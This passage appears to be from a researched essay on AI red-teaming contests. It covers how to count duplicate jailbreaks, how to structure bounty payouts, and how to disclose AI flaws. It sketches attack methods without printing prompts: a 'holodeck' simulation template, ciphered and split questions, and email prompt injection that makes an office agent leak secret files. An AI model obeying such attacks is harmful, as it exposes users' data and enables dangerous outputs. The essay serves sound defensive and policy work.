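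Suppose ten people jailbreak the same model by telling it, each in different words, that it is inside a simulation whose settings they control. Two more people use methods unrelated to that one or to each other. One writes the forbidden question in a cipher, and the other splits it into harmless-looking parts. The company then retrains its filter once, and the cipher and the split question both stop working.

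Under the root-cause test, the ten wordings are one flaw, and the cipher and the split question are two more. This matches most people's intuition, but the judge can't point to a line of code as the cause. The cause of the first flaw might be that the model follows instructions in text that looks like a control panel, or that it follows instructions from untrusted people. The second description is so general that it could cover half the attacks in the contest.

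Under the shared-fix test, the cipher and the split question count as one flaw because the same retraining stopped both. The researchers could not have predicted this. A company could also reduce what it owes by waiting and making one large repair. If it instead blocked only the exact text of each report, the ten wordings would count as ten flaws.

A test based on shared effect would count all twelve reports as one flaw if they all got the same forbidden question answered. It would also count one method many times if it caused many kinds of harm. In the injection contest, 63 nearly identical attacks used a simulated "holodeck" and fake controls. Together they worked on 21 of the 41 harmful behaviors and on nine models.

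| Test | Ten wordings | Cipher and split question | One template, 21 harmful behaviors | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same root cause | One flaw | Two flaws | One flaw | New ideas |
| Same fix | One or more, depending on the fix | One flaw | Usually one flaw | Reports that lead to separate repairs |
| Same effect | One flaw | One flaw | 21 flaws | Coverage of harms |

Comparing texts is not a reliable way to count distinct attacks. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies, so an attack with one changed comma counted as new. They also acknowledge that they don't know how to treat a participant who makes many attempts with a single strategy. A looser comparison would merge the ten wordings, but it might also merge two different attacks that share a long introduction.

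A more useful test would train a small filter on the first report alone and check whether the second still gets through. If it does, the second report contains something the first did not. The company could set the training procedure before the contest, so that it couldn't choose a repair to suit its budget. The result might depend on which report came first, though, and a small filter may not behave like the one in the product. Nobody appears to have used this test to divide prize money, so a sponsor should try it on old reports first.

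When repeated reports of a method all come from one person, they are weaker evidence that attackers will find it easily. A single participant submitted all 63 holodeck attacks, so they show that the template was versatile but are little evidence of how many people would think of it.

### Fixes that only lower the odds

Adding a missing check to a smart contract removes the flaw, and rerunning the exploit confirms it. Retraining an AI model usually lowers an attack's success rate without reducing it to zero. If retraining cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 2%, an attacker who can try 50 times still has a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

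Newer models can remain vulnerable to older attacks. Dziemian and colleagues tried their 2,679 selected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, and 16% of them (more than 400) worked. That was well below the 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The agent's case is easier because the company can repair the system around the model. If the agent can send files only to addresses that its user has approved, the malicious email may still cause the model to attempt the transfer, but the agent can't send the file to the attacker. However, the agent then needs the user's approval before sending a file to a new customer. The company can't restrict the jailbreak this way because the harmful product is the answer itself.

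A report is still useful if the fix fails or only partly works, because the company can add the attack to a permanent test set and measure its success rate on every later version. The company should pay when it confirms the flaw, because a researcher who had to wait for the success rate to reach zero might never be paid.

### Three ways to pay for the same results

Suppose a sponsor has $80,000 for awards and an agent to test in 40 scenarios. Ana and nine others find versions of the same template, which works in 20 scenarios. Ben finds a different method that works in five other scenarios. The table shows how the awards change depending on whether the judge counts the ten versions as one flaw or ten. The shared pool uses a decay factor of 0.9 and gives every flaw the same severity.

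| Payout rule | Judge counts two flaws | Judge counts eleven flaws |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 for the first report of each flaw | Ben and the first template finder get $8,000 each; the sponsor pays $16,000 | All eleven people get $8,000; the sponsor owes $88,000 |
| Shared pool of $80,000 | Ben gets $57,661; the others get $2,234 each | All eleven people get $7,273 |
| $2,000 to the first person to break each scenario | Ben gets $10,000; the template finders get $40,000 between them | The same |

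The decision about which findings are duplicates affects the sponsor's cost under a fixed price, but under a shared pool it instead moves about $50,000 to or from Ben. Paying for coverage of a test set avoids the decision and caps the sponsor's cost at $80,000.

When a contest pays for first breaks, people also gain nothing from extra accounts. Zanolini and Le prove that, when scores are exact, a rule based only on the score before and after each step resists both splitting and merging only if it pays each step for the progress it adds. The number of scenarios broken is one measure of progress. Prizes for rank are more vulnerable. Zanolini and Le applied one contest's published prizes to the record of its entries and found that a winner could have earned $9,600 instead of $6,000 by entering under two names.

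Gray Swan's 2025 contest paid for coverage differently. Its main leaderboards counted one break per person for each model and behavior, so the hundredth person to break a model still earned credit. This rewards broad effort and lets the organizers count how many people can break each model. Gray Swan banned multiple registrations, which would have let one person get credit for the same break twice.

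Coverage payments have their own weakness because the organizer decides what counts as progress. If 20 of the 40 scenarios are nearly the same, the template's finders earn four times as much as Ben for one idea. Someone who finds a leak that fits none of the scenarios earns nothing.

Paying only the first person to report a flaw normally encourages rushed reports. That matters less here because the attack is the whole report and a program can check it. The organizer can also announce which scenarios people have already broken, without revealing how, so that others stop working on them.

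### A $100,000 contest for an agent

The following contest uses the office agent. The sponsor freezes the software that its customers use but fills the test accounts with invented files. Gray Swan seems to have taken this approach in its latest contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the targets as production agent systems, and Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the tests take place in simulated environments.

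| Purpose | Budget | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios with secret files and an attacker who only sends an email | $30,000 | $3,000 for the first accepted attack on each |
| 30 less serious scenarios | $30,000 | $1,000 for the first accepted attack on each |
| 15 hidden scenarios | $15,000 | $1,000 each for the earliest method that works there |
| Leaks that the scenarios don't cover | $10,000 | Experts grade severity |
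| Small awards | $5,000 | $50 for each person's first accepted attack, up to 100 people |
| Test runs, graders and appeals | $10,000 | Paid as needed |

Researchers practice on a copy of the agent for free. Each formal submission costs $8, which the sponsor refunds if the attack is accepted. A program runs the attack 20 times with new seeds and accepts it if the secret file reaches the attacker at least five times. After the deadline, the sponsor tries every accepted method on the hidden scenarios, changing only the file name and the address.

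Suppose Ana is first with the template and breaks 20 of the public scenarios, four of them serious, and eight of the hidden ones. She earns $28,000 for the public scenarios, $8,000 for the hidden ones and the $50 award. Ben breaks five public scenarios, two of them serious, and two hidden ones, which earns him $11,050. Nine other people use the template after Ana and get $50 each. The sponsor pays $47,550 in awards, and the money for unbroken scenarios can stay on offer for the next version of the agent.

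Ana's award is large for one idea, but it reflects how much damage the idea could do. The other nine have more reason to complain, since they may have done the same work a day later. Sharing each scenario's prize among everyone who broke it would treat them better, but it would also reward people for opening extra accounts and reduce Ana's pay for originality.

Evidence from AI contests supports several of these choices. Some attacks failed on a second run, which justifies the fresh runs. The limit of one payment per scenario addresses a problem seen at DEF CON. The organizers introduced a $50 award for single prompts, but stopped paying it for jailbreaks by the end of the first day because people could mass-produce them. They kept a $500 award for more systematic failures. The evidence for the small awards is weaker and comes from the same event. One security engineer stayed because of the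 $50 payments, learned to demonstrate systematic failures and eventually earned $2,350.

The fee rests on theory and on the calculation for a 5% attack. Nobody has tested whether $8 would also drive away good researchers.

The prices are based on analogy. The ratio of $3,000 to $1,000 is close to Code4rena's weights for High and Medium flaws, but no one has shown that it suits leaks by AI agents. It is also uncertain whether $100,000 would attract the right people. Kahn reports that Gray Swan's latest contest offered $300,000. Kahn also reports that Gray Swan's chief executive thinks fewer people can now break leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

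No one has directly tested coverage payments against a shared pool either. A sponsor could do so by randomly splitting participants into two groups, giving each group the same agent and half the award money, and paying one group by coverage and the other from a pool. The sponsor would then compare how many of the serious scenarios each group broke and how many of the hidden ones its methods could reach.

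## Disclosing flaws in AI systems

In audit contests, flaws are reported in secret, fixed and then published. This order depends on the fix removing the flaw. A repair to an AI system may only make an attack work less often, and later training may undo the repair. The same attack may also work on a rival's model, whose maker does not know about it.

### How long fixes take

In July 2025, CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the flaws looked useless until the testers combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combination worked about half the time and let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and described them publicly in September, a sequence close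 to the one audit contests follow.

OpenAI, by contrast, repaired its biological safeguards in rounds. From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened its defenses, and the institute tried again. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or retraining its filters. Towards the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. Jailbreaking had become harder, but there was no point at which OpenAI could have declared the flaw gone and released the details.

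A quick fix can also make a system less useful. In June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The government restricted foreign access three days after the launch, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Within about two weeks, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic considers full resistance to jailbreaks "probably impossible".

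None of these accounts covers whether the repairs still worked in later models. A company that keeps old attacks as a permanent test set could publish the share that work again without describing the attacks.

### One attack, several models

Gray Swan's late-2025 prompt injection contest gives the best figures on how often attacks that succeed against one AI model also work on others. The organizers reran a selection of successful attacks on every model in the contest. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 44 of these attacks had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the others. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 but worked 25–64% of the time on other vulnerable models.

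Forty-four attacks are a small sample, and participants could reuse an idea from one model on the next, which may have inflated the results. Still, the reports that would most help the whole industry seem to be those sent to the company with the strongest model. But each company received only the attacks on its own model and on openly available ones, so the makers of weaker models didn't get the set of attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5.

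Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models. Each company could block it within ten days, and attackers would need 200 days on average to find it themselves. If the researcher tells one company and nobody passes the report on, attackers have an 84% chance of finding the jailbreak within a year and using it on the other four companies' models. If all five companies know from the start, attackers have a 5% chance of finding it before the companies block it. Even if each of the four additional companies had a 2% chance of leaking the jailbreak in that time, the total risk would be only about 12%.

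The answer changes for a method so obscure that attackers would need an average of 20 years to find it. Their chance of finding it within a year is about 5%, while sharing it carries a risk of about 8%, nearly all from leaks. Secrecy looks better for the first year, but by the end of the second the chance of discovery has passed 9%. Keeping a flaw from rivals therefore makes sense only if it is very hard to find, and its owner can't easily know whether it is.

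Anthropic argued in an early post, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, that developers need a process for disclosing significant risks to each other. *FMF Information-Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, exchange information about flaws, including jailbreaks. The group's later *Progress Update* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks. However, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors. Both accounts can be true, because outsiders can't see what companies share privately.

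### Secrecy about biological jailbreaks

The bounties for universal jailbreaks on biological threats have the strictest terms. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and participants in Anthropic's program need the company's consent to discuss a jailbreak, even after it has been fixed.

The danger of the method is a good reason to keep it secret. A working universal jailbreak could help someone build a weapon. It may also work on open-weight models, and nobody can patch the copies people have already downloaded. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, generally publishes the flaws it finds, but its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* allows it to withhold details that would "foreseeably cause more harm than benefit", especially when no one can patch the affected system.

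Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, accept that a powerful jailbreak is unsafe to post openly, but they object to confidentiality agreements that last forever and cover everything. They argue that these agreements mostly "safeguard the reputation of individual labs", and that it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. The companies also grade the reports themselves and have reason to play down a successful attack. Both writers have found universal jailbreaks or run a team that has, so they would gain from more freedom to publish, but they also know the process firsthand.

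Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Researchers who refuse to sign can stay silent or post the jailbreak on social media. They go too far in saying that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak, since Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for such reports. A stronger example for their argument is SpaceXAI, which sent only an automated reply in October 2025 when Barton-Cooper emailed evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

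Google gives a different reason for rejecting jailbreak disclosure programs, saying that repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Some evidence supports each side, since Anthropic blocked one narrow technique in about two weeks and OpenAI spent months on its biological safeguards. But slow repairs are a weak reason to refuse reports, because a company needs examples of jailbreaks to train and test its defenses.

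Anthropic's program for jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking skills is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to government pressure after the suspension. The difference in subject may also explain some of it, because defenders can use knowledge of an attack to repair software, while few people could use instructions for a pathogen to protect anyone.

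That difference justifies hiding the prompts and the model's answers, but not how many people succeeded, how long the repair took or whether other companies were warned. Without this information from OpenAI, for example, outsiders couldn't tell whether it doubled its biology reward because attacks had succeeded or because they had failed. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, withholds hazardous material and says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions, but it doesn't let developers remove unfavorable results.

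Attackers can learn that a method exists even from an announcement without details, and people search harder for something they know is there. This probably matters little for universal jailbreaks, because Anthropic already says publicly that people are likely to find some eventually.

A government can also overreact to a report. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had a large financial interest in saying so, but it later found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. A report that mentions a jailbreak without stating its severity can therefore mislead its recipients.

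Anthropic and its partners have drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks. One of its four scores measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero on this measure, while a public one gets the full score. This is a reasonable measure of danger, but it lets a researcher who is tired of waiting raise the severity by publishing. The developer can also raise the final grade if the flaw cannot be fixed soon, which gives a confidential flaw some chance of prompt attention.

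### One form for many recipients

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarizes a proposal from 34 researchers for standard flaw reports, legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, and a center that passes each report to everyone affected. A standard report would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw, and name the policy it violates. For a flaw in a model's answers, it would also state how often the bad answer appears. The center would decide how long a flaw stays secret and handle requests to extend that period.

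Longpre, Zhu and colleagues then compared 12 existing reporting systems. One form had seven fields and another had 53, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks researchers who find a flaw in several companies' services to report it to each company separately, so a researcher may have to describe the same attack repeatedly.

FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting AI flaws, requires six fields and offers up to 30. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may itself be a crime. Otherwise it produces a report that other software can read, which the researcher can keep or send to selected developers, government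 agencies and databases.

Researchers can now use the standard form, FLARE-AI, but the center that Longpre and Appel proposed doesn't yet exist. Several organizations have committed to connect to FLARE-AI, and it can send reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. FLARE-AI doesn't verify or grade jailbreaks, and it doesn't enforce deadlines. Its creators have tested the form with security researchers but haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form automatically suggests recipients, which can include incident databases that publish some or all of the reports they receive. A short list of developers and government institutes would be a safer default for biological jailbreaks.

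A common form also needs someone to receive it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) finds that only 16% of the vendors it studied specify which AI flaws they accept or exclude. Another 44% don't mention AI in their policies, and 39% either dismiss reports about AI or have no way to receive them.

### Protection for the researcher

Looking for jailbreaks usually breaks an AI company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban the people who do it. A safe harbor is a promise not to punish research that follows agreed rules. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the policy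 doesn't necessarily cover all research on AI (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. Customers that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, to relax restrictive terms of service to a limited extent, and to support researchers if somebody else sues them over authorized work. This puts the 2025 proposal for legal protection into practice, but only at companies that choose to adopt the safe harbor.

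The promise also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Suppose Ana finds a jailbreak in a model whose maker has adopted the safe harbor. To learn whether a rival's model has the same flaw, she has to try the jailbreak on that model, and she has no protection unless the rival has made the same promise. A coordination center with permission from several companies could run that test for her.

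### What the law makes companies report

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten US state bills, four of which have become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report incidents. They don't make researchers liable, but they also contain no safe harbor for authorized security research that uses an advanced model. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and requires incident reports within 15 days, while the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must report serious incidents to regulators, within two days if the incident affects critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the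 Code of Practice*.

These duties apply to incidents, so they probably wouldn't cover a jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone has misused it. They do little to create the kind of public record that contests leave. They could even make a company less willing to receive reports, because a written warning might later help prove the company was negligent.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against treating incident reporting and information sharing as one task. The Forum has an interest in this distinction because broader rules would burden its members, but the distinction is still useful. A regulator mainly needs to know what harm occurred and how the company responded, while a rival developer needs to know how the attack works, quickly and in enough detail to test its own model.

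### Three timing rules

An AI program can publish on a fixed date, after a fix, or after a delay but without the method.

| Timing rule | Example | Flaws it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Transluce generally publishes security flaws within 60 days of telling the developer | Software flaws and agent flaws with a specific repair | Attackers may learn the method before a late repair |
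| Release after a fix | OpenAI asks researchers not to publicize a flaw while it works on a fix | Flaws that a test can confirm are gone | The company controls the date |
| Delayed summary without the method | SecureBio reports results but withholds hazardous details | Biological jailbreaks and attacks on models that nobody can patch | Outsiders can't reproduce the result |

A fixed deadline gives a slow company a reason to hurry. When Anthropic finds flaws in other organizations' software, it aims to share the details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or once a patch is out. Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide* reports that the 30-day deadline replaces a 90-day one and applies to reports made from January 2027. The contrast with Anthropic's biology bounty makes some sense, because publishing a biological jailbreak on a fixed day would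 harm users and bystanders even though the flaw may be impossible to fix.

Publishing a flaw after it is fixed suits cases like the one in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI runs the product on its own computers, so it could fix the flaw for every customer at once and rerun the attack to check that the fix worked. The program should still set a final date for publication, which Sherlock's bounty rules lack. If customers install the software themselves, the researcher should also give them time to update.

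For a universal biological jailbreak, a program could set a deadline for publishing a summary instead of the method. The company would warn affected rivals and a government institute within days. After 60 days, it would publish the model's name, the dates, the severity, and the attack's success rate before and after the repair, so readers could see whether the flaw remained. An independent tester would have to confirm the figures. The company would keep the prompts and dangerous answers secret, and the researcher could take public credit. Gray Swan's organizers already offer something similar by testing models on request against unreleased attacks.

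When a prompt injection works on many companies' agents, one company may block the harmful action in a day while others need weeks. The researcher should therefore warn all of them before the first repair becomes public. If the companies then held their announcements until a shared deadline, the fastest one would not reveal the method to attackers while the others were still vulnerable.

Some flaws need no period of secrecy. If a model flatters users or handles mental health crises badly, disclosing the flaw does little to help attackers and lets users choose another product. Transluce decides such cases individually, partly by asking whether a fix is feasible and whether waiting would help or harm the public.
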